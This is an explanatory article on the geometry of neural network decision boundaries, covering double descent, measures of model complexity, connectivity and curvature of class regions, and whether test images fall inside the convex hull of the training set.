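Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. The error first falls, because a larger model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because the model also starts to fit accidents of the training sample. In neural networks and some other models, the error can then fall again. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019. The peak between the two descents lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size at which the model can fit the training data exactly.

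Somepalli and colleagues reproduced double descent in ResNet-18 networks of different widths. The width sets the number of filters in each layer, and the standard value is 64. They gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images false labels, trained each network for 4,000 epochs, and tested it on correctly labelled images. Test error had a minimum at width 4, peaked at width 10, and then fell steadily. When all the training labels were correct, test error had no pronounced peak.

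The regions changed along with the error. At width 4, the network did not fit the false labels. On a plane through three correctly labelled images, it classified only one of them correctly, and its confidence was low. At width 10, it classified all three correctly, but its regions had broken into many small fragments. By width 20, the regions were less fragmented and their boundaries were becoming smooth again.

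To check this on more than a few planes, the researchers counted the connected single-label pieces on each of 1,000 planes and used the average as a fragmentation score. With false labels, the score peaked sharply near the interpolation threshold, and with all labels correct, it had a smaller peak near width 7. The reproducibility score dipped in the same range, so two networks near the threshold fragmented the plane differently even if they differed only in their starting weights. Fragments on a plane may be connected outside it, but this would not explain why their number peaks where the error does.

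### Why the error peaks

False labels in the training set could raise the test error in two ways. A network that fits a false label must assign at least a small patch around the mislabelled image to the wrong class, and some test images may fall inside that patch. Fitting the label may also disturb the boundaries elsewhere and create fragments that aren't needed to fit any training label.

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the unnecessary fragments are the main cause of the peak. They measured how far 5,000 images lay from the edge of their region in ten random directions. These distances are longer than the margin defined earlier, which is the shortest distance to the boundary. From width 10 upwards, the median distance grew, both for all the images and for the mislabelled ones alone. The mislabelled images that the network had fitted lay just inside a region of the false class at width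 10, and in the middle of one at width 64. These patches therefore grew while the test error fell, though one would expect them to shrink if they caused the peak. The fragments are unnecessary because wide networks fit almost all the false labels with far fewer of them.

Distances in random directions give little information about the natural images near a mislabelled one. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, stayed closer to the data manifold by making a series of slightly altered copies of each training image and measuring how steeply the loss changed along the series. In convolutional networks trained with 20% noisy labels, the steepness peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. Wide networks confidently predicted the false label for a large range of altered copies, rather than fitting it with a narrow spike and being correct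 everywhere else, as large models do in the common picture of overfitting.

Large patches of the wrong class do some harm. In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues gave false labels to 80% of the training images in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent on the other 80 classes but not on the corrupted ones. Their explanation is that wide networks lose accuracy near mislabelled images but gain more near correctly labelled ones, so the average error falls as long as false labels are a minority. This is compatible with fragmentation causing the peak, but it means that the patches still contribute to the errors of wide networks.

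The peak does not always occur where the network first fits its training data exactly. In simple models the error peaks where the training error reaches zero, but Somepalli and colleagues found that the width-10 network had not yet fitted some of the false labels. Gamba and colleagues also saw an early peak when they trained ResNets on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They suspect that the steps between the widths were too coarse to locate the threshold precisely.

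Double descent can occur without false labels, since Gamba and colleagues also observed it with the original labels of CIFAR-100. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier findings that more false labels make the peak higher. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent in networks that learned modular arithmetic from partly false answers, across different activation functions, proportions of false answers and optimisers (procedures for updating the weights).

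The double descent peak is much harder to find in ordinary practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show double descent. A likely reason is the use of early stopping and other forms of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting every detail of its training data. The experiments with false labels and thousands of epochs show what can happen to the regions under conditions that engineers normally avoid.

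### Model size or effective complexity

Double descent appears in plots of test error against the number of weights. Researchers disagree about whether that number measures complexity. If it does not, the second descent may be compatible with the U-shaped curve of classical statistics.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments without neural networks. One used decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes called leaves and give one answer for each. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their answers. The second descent began exactly at this switch. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier, and when they varied only the leaves or only the trees, there was no second descent.

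Curth and colleagues found a similar hidden switch in linear regression. When there are more features than training examples, the usual solution is the one with the smallest weights that fit the data. This is equivalent to a regression on a fixed number of combined features. Adding more features improves the combinations but does not increase their number. They could produce curves with several peaks by changing the order in which they added the two kinds of features.

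They then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number. All the models they studied predict a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x₀) = s₁(x₀)·y₁ + … + sₙ(x₀)·yₙ, where n is the number of training examples. The effective number of parameters is

p = n × average over test inputs x₀ of [s₁(x₀)² + … + sₙ(x₀)²]

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so p = n/k. With 10,000 examples, p is 10,000 for one neighbour and 1,000 for ten. In the experiments with trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression, p never increased after the switch. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against p, the curves became U-shaped.

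The three researchers deliberately left deep networks out of this study, but later extended the approach to them in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), which treats training as a sequence of linear approximations, one for each step. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a related explanation for both linear models and neural networks. In this account, the effective dimensionality is roughly the number of combinations of weights that the data determine strongly. It rises as weights are added, up to the threshold, and then falls as further weights share the same information.

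Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the measure of Curth and colleagues is implicitly based on the test error, so it rules out double descent by construction. They propose a measure based on the gradients in the formula for a training step:

C = 1 − average over pairs of inputs of [⟨∇θ f(x), ∇θ f(x′)⟩ / (‖∇θ f(x)‖ · ‖∇θ f(x′)‖)]²

where ‖a‖ is the length of a list, the square root of ⟨a, a⟩. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the network with three hidden units, its square is 0.69 for the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), but only 0.08 for (1, 2) and (4, 0). If all scores must move together, C is zero, and if training can change each of them independently, C is close to one. Since the gradients of a neural network change during training, Allerbo and Schön average C over all steps and give more weight to those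 that reduce the loss most.

They found that for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and for linear regression on random features, C keeps rising with model size, and the double descent remains. For neural networks and boosting, C eventually falls as the models get larger, and the double descent disappears when they plot the error against C. They also found that one of the original neural network experiments changed how it set the starting weights at the threshold. Networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of a slightly smaller network, while those above it started from random weights.

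By both measures, larger models can be less complex, but adding trees to a forest lowers p and raises C. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "complexity" should mean. Someone who chooses a network by its width still faces the error peak, and a large width alone doesn't guarantee a low error. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes wide two-layer networks, with only the second layer trained, that fitted the MNIST training set perfectly but had very large test errors.

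Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trace the problem to the choice of a single network. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and SGD picks one of them. A Bayesian prediction would instead average over all of them, weighting each by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. They prove an upper bound on the excess test loss, and one of its four terms is the gap between the single network's prediction and the Bayesian one.

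To estimate this gap, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The best possible prediction is a confidence of 10% in each class, which gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. At width 14, near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confident about unpredictable labels. An average over networks sampled with a noisy version of SGD had a loss of 2.303. With 20% random labels, single networks also had a peak in loss, but the average had no pronounced peak. Averaging many ordinary SGD networks helped too, although with completely random labels, averaging 16 of them shrank the peak but didn't remove it.

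This fits well with the plane experiments. If networks near the threshold put their fragments in different places, averaging their confidences should cancel many of the fragments. But the evidence is limited, because the bound may be far from the actual loss and the sampling only approximates a Bayesian average. Cheng and Spiegel also do not claim that the gap is the largest term in every setting.

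### What the training set leaves open

Even far from the threshold, the training set does not fully determine the boundaries. Two ResNet-18 networks that are each 95.3% accurate on the test set can disagree on at most 9.4% of its images, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. On the planes between images, such networks disagreed at 16.3% of the points. The test set cannot show which network is right there, because a blend of a frog and an aeroplane usually has no correct label.

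Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test images but draw dramatically different boundaries. Their accuracy figures do not support the claim of similar predictions. ResNet-18 is 95.3% accurate and the vision transformer 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least about a fifth of the test images. Training one design repeatedly gives better evidence that networks with the same accuracy can have different boundaries.

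The optimiser also affects where the boundaries fall. Somepalli and colleagues combined SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. For ResNet-18, this raised agreement between runs from 83.7% to 87.2%, but accuracy only from 95.3% to 95.7%. For the vision transformer, agreement barely changed and accuracy fell slightly. Greater consistency between runs therefore does not guarantee better boundaries. These results also do not explain why training tends to choose boundaries that work for new images, or whether a preference for simple ones is responsible.

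The labels only partly determine where the boundaries go, and more information about each training image can determine more of their placement. In distillation, a "student" network learns from the confidences of a trained "teacher" network as well as, or instead of, the original labels. For example, the teacher might assign a small probability of "dog" to a particular picture of a cat. Somepalli and colleagues found that, for almost every combination of designs they tried, distillation brought the student's regions closer to the teacher's than ordinary training from the same starting weights did.

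## The measured shape of learned regions

A map of one plane cannot show whether a class region is in one piece, so researchers have built paths and surfaces in the full input space and measured distances to the boundary there.

Some pictures of decision boundaries cannot show distances either, because they are projections. A cross-section, such as those of SplineCam or Somepalli and colleagues, shows only the inputs on one plane, so each point is one input and distances are true. A projection flattens the whole input space onto the page. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that a projection can put different inputs on the same spot, that it distorts distances, and that nobody can work back from a spot to the original input. Regions that never overlap in the input space may overlap in a projection.

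### Paths between images with the same label

Many researchers once assumed that a network builds a separate small region around each cluster of training examples. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested this by looking for a path between two inputs with the same label:

1. Check the straight line between the two inputs. Each point on it is a blend of the two.
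2. If part of the line has another label, take the midpoint. If the midpoint itself has the wrong label, replace it with the nearest input found that has the right one.
3. Treat each half of the path as a new pair and repeat, until every checked point has the right label.

The points they checked were ten thousand times closer together than the two original inputs. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), reports results for CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The researchers tested three kinds of pairs, 1,000 of each. In the first kind, both inputs were ordinary photographs. In the other two, the second input was either a photograph of something else or random noise, which the researchers had altered until the network gave it the same label as the first input. They found a path in every case,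 and three other networks gave similar results.

The paths had about ten intermediate points and were almost straight, on average only 0.01% longer than the direct line between their ends. A path of that length can stray from the line by at most about 0.7% of the line's length. The small detours are still necessary. In one example, the direct line crossed the regions of four other classes, while the path stayed within one region.

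The regions are not convex. A convex region would contain every blend of its members, but only about 80% of random blends of two images kept the images' label, and blends of five or more usually lost it.

All thousand attempts succeeded, which suggests that fewer than 0.3% of such pairs are unconnected. The region could still have small isolated pieces in parts of the space that none of the three kinds of pairs reach. The paths could also leave the region briefly between two checked points, although the points are too closely spaced for long gaps.

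In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) examined the straight lines between images, using a network that separated ships from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. They drew a line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 89% of the lines stayed entirely within the ship region. Such lines connected each of these ships directly to at least 220 others, and connected every pair either directly or through a chain of other ships. The connectivity theorem for narrow networks does not explain this, because the first hidden layer had 700 units, more than the 200 inputs.

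It was an easier case than ImageNet. With two classes, a line that leaves one region can only enter the other. The network also received 200 wavelet coefficients, which summarise each image, instead of the pixels, and its test accuracy was 84%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call the ship region star-shaped, which would mean that a straight line from some central point to any other point in the region stays inside it. Their counts do not establish this, because they cover only lines between test images.

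The images along a connecting path may not be recognisable. The midpoint between two photographs of ships looks like a double exposure, and a detour of 0.7% barely changes that. If one end of the path is altered noise, much of the path is also close to noise. The network's region for "puma" is connected partly because it includes many inputs that no person would call a puma.

### Paths of high confidence, and untrained networks

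A network could give every point on a path the same label even if its confidence in that label fell almost to its confidence in the next most likely class. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) therefore used a stricter condition and looked for paths on which the loss stays at or below 0.001. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the class, so this limit corresponds to a confidence of 99.9%.

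Researchers started with two ImageNet photographs that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, classified with very high confidence. Along the straight line between them, the loss usually rises to a peak. The researchers took the input at the peak and adjusted it to lower the loss, moving it only at right angles to the line. The adjustment was nearly invisible, with a largest pixel change of 1 to 5% of the image's maximum. There was then hardly any loss along the two straight segments connecting the adjusted input to the photographs. Repeating the step could remove any small peaks that remained.

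Vrabel and colleagues drew straight lines between the images in 5,000 pairs of photographs from the same class, and in 5,000 pairs where one image came from another class and had been altered to receive the same label. The median rise in loss from the less confident image to the peak along the line was 0.47 for the ordinary pairs and 5.30 for the pairs with an altered image. A rise of 0.47 cuts the confidence to 63% of its starting value, and a rise of 5.30 cuts it to 0.5%. Altered images are thus connected to the natural images of their new class, but by more crooked paths.

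A low-loss path also existed in a ResNet-18 with random weights. Such a network does not classify any natural image confidently, so the researchers optimised random noise until its predicted label had almost full confidence. After two rounds of adjustment, a four-segment path joined two such inputs with a loss below 0.001 throughout. In another experiment, the loss peaks on direct lines between inputs fell early in training and then levelled off. Training seems to straighten the paths, but it may not be what connects the regions. If regions are also connected in untrained networks, connectedness cannot explain why trained networks generalise.

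Vrabel and colleagues suggest that connected regions are a general effect of high dimension, using an argument from percolation theory. Suppose each square of a large grid is filled at random with probability p. If p is small, the filled squares form isolated clusters. Above a critical value, about 0.59 in two dimensions, one huge cluster runs through the whole grid. The critical value falls as the number of dimensions rises, because each cell has more neighbours. A cell in the space of CIFAR-10 images has 6,144 neighbours. If each independently had a 10% chance of sharing the cell's label, about 614 would share it, and the cell would be very unlikely to be cut off.

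To apply this to a network, they divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes inside any of them. They conjecture that, in a network with random weights, the probability that two random inputs with similar outputs are unconnected shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

The argument treats the outputs in neighbouring cubes as independent, which Vrabel and colleagues call unrealistic. Neighbouring inputs nearly always have similar outputs. They expect this correlation to make connections more likely, but it does not have to. A region made of two distant balls also has strongly correlated neighbours, but is disconnected. The conjecture is a plausible reason to expect connected regions, but it is far from a proof and does not cover trained networks.

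### Loops and holes

A region is connected if a path inside it joins any two of its points. A connected region can still have a hole. A flat ring is connected, but a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point while staying inside the region. Equivalently, every loop can be filled with a surface that stays inside the region, like a soap film on a loop of wire.

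Persistent homology is the usual tool for finding holes in data. It joins sample points that lie within a growing distance of each other and records which loops appear and disappear. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) explain in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* that it generally fails in spaces with as many dimensions as those of images, because samples cannot cover the space and the distances between points are nearly all alike, so no distance separates nearby points from distant ones.

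Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, avoid both problems by constructing the filling surface directly. They take four images with the same label, x₀₀, x₁₀, x₁₁ and x₀₁, and join them into a loop with the path search of Fawzi and colleagues. The first attempt at a surface blends the four corners:

B(u,v) = (1−u)(1−v)·x₀₀ + u(1−v)·x₁₀ + (1−u)v·x₀₁ + uv·x₁₁

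Here u and v run from 0 to 1. The program computes the network's label at a grid of points on this patch. If any label is wrong, it divides the patch into four. It keeps the loop fixed but moves each new interior corner that has the wrong label to a nearby input with the right label. It then tests the smaller patches in the same way.

The program accepts a patch if every grid point has the right label. It also accepts a patch without checking its interior if all four corners have the right label and lie very close together. The limit is a typical difference of half a grey level per number, on the scale from 0 to 255. If some patches still meet neither condition after 14 rounds of division, the loop counts as unresolved.

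The researchers tested six ImageNet classifiers, four convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with one loop for each of the 1,000 classes. The program filled each of the 6,000 loops in at most ten rounds. For DenseNet-121, only 6.5% of the first patches passed without division, and the average surface had 24,248 patches. For Swin-T, a transformer, 41.5% passed without division, and the average surface had 4,462 patches.

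On CIFAR-100, the program filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in two networks with random weights. Sampled points on the first patch had the right label 82% of the time in the trained networks and 7% of the time in the random ones. A network with random weights gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to subtract each class's average score to obtain several regions. This changed the network's regions, so the difference in results may not be due to training alone. The program may also have missed surfaces that would fill the 643 unresolved loops, so those loops do not prove that there are holes.

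The work needed to fill a loop also showed no clear relation to test accuracy across eight snapshots taken during training. For about one class in five, visiting the same four images in a different order changed whether the first patch passed.

To check that the program would not also fill loops around real holes, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with 3,072 dimensions and a known hole. The region was a flat ring in two dimensions and unbounded in the other 3,070. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, the program filled a loop beside it at once but could not fill the loop around it, where 14,732 patches were still unresolved at the last round. The program correctly left loops unfilled around holes of radius 0.5 or more, but it missed holes of radius 0.25 or less and accepted the loops around them as filled.

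The results for real networks therefore hold only at this resolution. A recheck of two accepted surfaces at 8,450 points found six points with the wrong label, all inside small patches that the program had accepted because of their size. Using a finer limit is also much harder. Reducing it from 1 grey level to 0.125 multiplied the average number of patches by 36 in successful cases, and 3 of 121 attempts at the finest setting failed.

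Even a perfect version of the test would miss some kinds of holes. In three dimensions, a loop can slip around a ball-shaped cavity, and only an obstacle that runs through the region, like a tunnel, can block it. In 3,072 dimensions, an obstacle must extend in at least 3,070 of them to block a loop, so a class region could contain many enclosed pockets of other classes and still pass the test.

### How far away the boundary is

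The distance from an image to the boundary depends on the direction. The margin is only the shortest of these distances, and its direction could be a rare exception. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured the distance in many directions from each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class.

For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Each altered image had to keep its pixel values within the permitted range. The search does not always find the smallest change, so the true boundary may be closer than they measured.

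The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on images moved a given distance in the first or tenth direction. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training set.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
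| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A distance of 0.25 is tiny, equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 numbers by little more than one step out of 255. For the ordinary network, moving that far in the best direction changes the label of nearly every image, and moving that far in the tenth-best direction still changes the label of most. The distance needed to change the label kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, though most of the growth came in the first few. People began to notice the changes to the images at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

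The boundary could still have been far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues looked for the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions for each image. It was usually close, and its distance increased smoothly as they added dimensions. This contradicts the idea that the nearby boundary consists of a few sharp spikes. The check covers only the combinations that reached the boundary at permitted pixel values, as few as 40% for the ordinary network.

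Fifty directions are also a small part of 3,072, and the search first finds those in which the boundary is nearest. An image can usually move much further in a random direction before its label changes. Each image has many directions in which a small move changes its label, but this is compatible with most directions being harmless.

The distance to the boundary varies between datasets and between images. On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy in the nearest direction fell to about 2% only at a distance of 2, eight times as far as on CIFAR-10. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship and aeroplane network, one image lay 0.178 from the boundary and another 2.14. In tests by Paiton and colleagues, the training method affected the distances much more than the network's design did. A wider network, WideResNet-70-16, had nearly the same distances as ResNet-50 after ordinary training, and greater ones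 after adversarial training.

The loop experiments' half a grey level per number adds up to a distance of about 0.11 for a CIFAR-sized image. In the ordinary ResNet-50, a change of length 0.1 can already move nearly half of the images across the boundary. The two studies used different networks, but a patch that Swaminathan and Akgün's program accepted by size could evidently have a thin sliver of another class running through it.

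### How the boundary bends

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A straight line has zero curvature. A surface can bend differently in different directions. A drinking straw of radius r has a curvature of 1/r around it and zero along it. These are its principal curvatures, the largest and smallest curvatures at a point, which occur in perpendicular directions. A decision boundary in a space of D dimensions has D − 1 principal curvatures at each point, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10. The sign of each principal curvature shows which side the boundary bends towards in that direction.

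Let F be the score of one class minus that of its neighbour, so that the boundary is where F = 0. The curvature along a direction v in the boundary is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖)

where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the input, and H is the table of its second derivatives. The circle of radius r, with F = x₁² + x₂² − r², shows that the formula works. Its gradient has length 2r and H doubles every vector, so κ = 2/(2r) = 1/r.

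This is of little use for an ordinary ReLU network, because its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth function in place of ReLU, which barely changed their accuracy.

Fawzi and colleagues had measured principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. The great majority were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. There were also more negative curvatures than positive ones, and the researchers used this imbalance to detect altered images. (The text of the 2017 version gives natural images a negative average curvature, while its table labels the same result positive.)

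Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that the boundaries in their network are far from flat. This is compatible with the finding of Fawzi and colleagues, who measured bending at single points, while Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight lines between boundary points that could be far apart. A surface that bends slightly at every point can still end up far from a plane. Even in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, treating the boundary as flat often worked well close to an image. Using the gradient at the image, they reached a boundary point that was, on average, only 1.06 times as far away as the nearest one they could find.

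Paiton and colleagues object to the formulas behind several earlier measurements. To obtain all the principal curvatures at once, researchers remove from H everything that involves the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The correct matrix for this is P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ/‖∇F‖², where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Both papers by Fawzi and colleagues, and a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, omit the division by ‖∇F‖², which is correct only if the gradient has length 1.

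Paiton and colleagues tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula from the thesis was wrong by 150 on average. A formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016, which includes the division, was wrong by 0.1. Nine correct values and one extra zero produce exactly this error, so the formula's only fault is that it also returns a value for the direction across the boundary. The new method describes the boundary with one dimension fewer from the start and had no measurable error.

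The correction hardly affects the claim that boundaries are flat in most directions. The missing division changes only the terms that involve the direction across the boundary, so it can distort a few of the 3,072 values but cannot make thousands of curved directions look flat. The size of the largest curvatures is less certain. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed correct values in their own settings, since their code may not have matched the printed formula.

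Paiton and colleagues also correct two earlier attempts to count the directions in which the boundary is near, by Tramèr and colleagues in 2017 and by Warren He and colleagues in 2018. Both attempts chose perpendicular directions and then clipped pixel values to the permitted range, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

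In their own measurements at 50 images, every boundary point had curvatures of both signs. The boundary was more curved in directions where it was close to the image than in random directions, and more curved near altered images than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened it in all these places, though only slightly in random directions. For eight of the ten classes, it also made the labels found around an image more varied and less closely related in meaning to the image's own label.

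### The area of the boundary

Besides the boundary's curvature at single points, researchers can measure its total area. Burfitt and colleagues estimate this area from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. If the layer extends a small distance ε to each side, its volume is about 2ε times the area. To estimate the volume, they choose random points in some part of the input space and find the share whose label can be altered by a change of size ε. The number of points needed does not grow with the number of dimensions.

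Researchers compared networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Among convolutional networks, those with higher test accuracy had smaller boundaries. For fully connected networks, the relation varied with the dataset and the training procedure, so a small boundary is not a reliable sign of good generalisation in every design. The method depends on a quick test that follows the gradient, but in networks trained for very long, the gradient often vanished at points far from the boundary. They advise against using this test away from the training data.

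### Large regions with nearby boundaries

A region can be connected, free of holes and very large, and still have its boundary close to every example. A sheet of paper, for instance, is in one piece and extends a long way in two directions, but no point inside it is more than about a twentieth of a millimetre from the surface. The path experiments test whether points are connected along the sheet, while the distance measurements show how close they are to its surface.

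The curvature study gives some evidence that class regions are thin in this way. Fawzi and colleagues found the 200 directions in which the boundary curved most across many images. These are 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, and a random change has about 6% of its squared length in them. The share is 36 to 41% for the smallest changes that alter a label, but only about 1% for the difference between two natural images. Moving from one photograph to another therefore largely avoids the directions in which the label changes easily, which helps explain why so many direct lines stay in one region.

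Real regions must be more intricate than a single sheet. Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver so that GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, although a person would still see a revolver. They could connect this image to a real photograph of a golf ball by adjusting the points along the path where the loss peaked. The "golf ball" region therefore extends from real golf balls to images that look almost the same as a photograph of a revolver. They also connected two synthetic inputs that the network classified as golf balls with virtually no loss. One looked vaguely like a golf ball, and the other was a fine pattern with no recognisable object.

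## Where new examples lie relative to the training set

The shape of the class regions does not explain why a new photograph usually falls in the correct one. A common explanation is that new examples lie between old ones. If a test image lies between several training images of cats, the network only has to assign the label "cat" to the space between them. Testing this idea requires an exact definition of "between".

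### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points x_1, …, x_n contains all their weighted averages:

x = a_1·x_1 + … + a_n·x_n, where no weight a_i is negative and the weights add up to 1

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use "extrapolation" for labelling a point outside the convex hull of the training set. They argue that when the data have more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new example lies outside this hull.

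*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* starts its argument from points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. The theorem, as the paper states it, is that a new point almost surely falls inside the sample's convex hull if the sample has more than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost surely outside if it has fewer. The threshold is about 10^13 points for 100 dimensions and about 10^459 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

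The first half of this statement is wrong, because the theorem they cite is about a different event. Near that sample size, a few points of the sample begin to fall inside the hull of the others, but any particular new point still has almost no chance of doing so. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out how many points the hull needs to fill a given share of the ball. For large d, it fills a share e^(−x) when the number of points is about

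n ≈ (d/2x)^(d/2)

A new point has an even chance when x = ln 2, or about 0.69. In 100 dimensions, that requires roughly 10^93 points. So 10^13 is only a minimum, and the correction strengthens the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues.

Images are not spread evenly through a ball, so the researchers also measured real datasets. They cut small patches from the centres of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, or shrank the whole images, and computed the share of test images inside the training hull. The share fell exponentially as they increased the number of dimensions to 147, and was negligible at far fewer dimensions than the full images have. The share cannot be higher for full images, because a point that is outside the hull when only some coordinates are considered is still outside it when all of them are.

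A network might still move new images inside the hull when it converts pixels into features, the last-hidden-layer values it uses to compute class scores. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which produces 512 features. For comparison, they used 512 random weighted sums of the pixels. The table gives the share of test images inside the training hull for random selections of 10, 20 or 30 features or sums.

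| Dataset | Random sums, 10 | 20 | 30 | Trained features, 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 12% | 0% | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 41% | 15% | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 48% | 22% | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 20 or 30 numbers per photograph, fewer photographs fell inside the hull when the numbers were trained features than when they were random sums. Training helps a network label new photographs, but not by bringing them inside the hull.

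### Outside the hull but fairly near it

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, at full size, lies outside the convex hull of its dataset's training images. For each test image, he found a flat surface with that image on one side and all the training images on the other, which is possible only if the image is outside the hull. The CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull when the images were represented by the 64 features of a trained ResNet.

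He then computed the distance from each test image to the nearest point of the hull. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 14 from the hull. For comparison, two training images are 19 apart on average, and the hull is 53 across at its widest. When he shuffled the pixels of all the images, or replaced the images with random points, the new points lay much farther from the hull. The training images therefore contain information about where new images will be, even though the new images lie outside the hull.

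The point of the hull nearest to a new image is usually a blend of a few training images. In one example, it combined 26 of the 50,000. In another, the closest single training image was considerably farther from the new image than the hull was, and the differences between the two images had little to do with the object they showed. Yousefzadeh concludes that a classifier has to extrapolate moderately, so its accuracy depends partly on how its boundaries continue beyond the hull.

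### Curved data

The convex hull may be the wrong test if the data lie on a curved surface. Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle. Their hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides, and every new point on the circle lies outside it. Yet each new point lies between two training points along the circle, and its distance from the nearer one is at most about 0.3% of the circle's radius.

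Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, makes this objection with a similar example, in which the points along an arc lie off the straight line between its ends. Balestriero and colleagues had already studied such a case. They sampled points from a curve that winds through many dimensions, although a single number specifies a position on it. The sample size needed for its convex hull to contain new points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. They took this to mean that a simple underlying structure does not prevent extrapolation, but the result can equally be a reason to stop using the hull.

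Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 features in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, preserved the original network's accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, nearly all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

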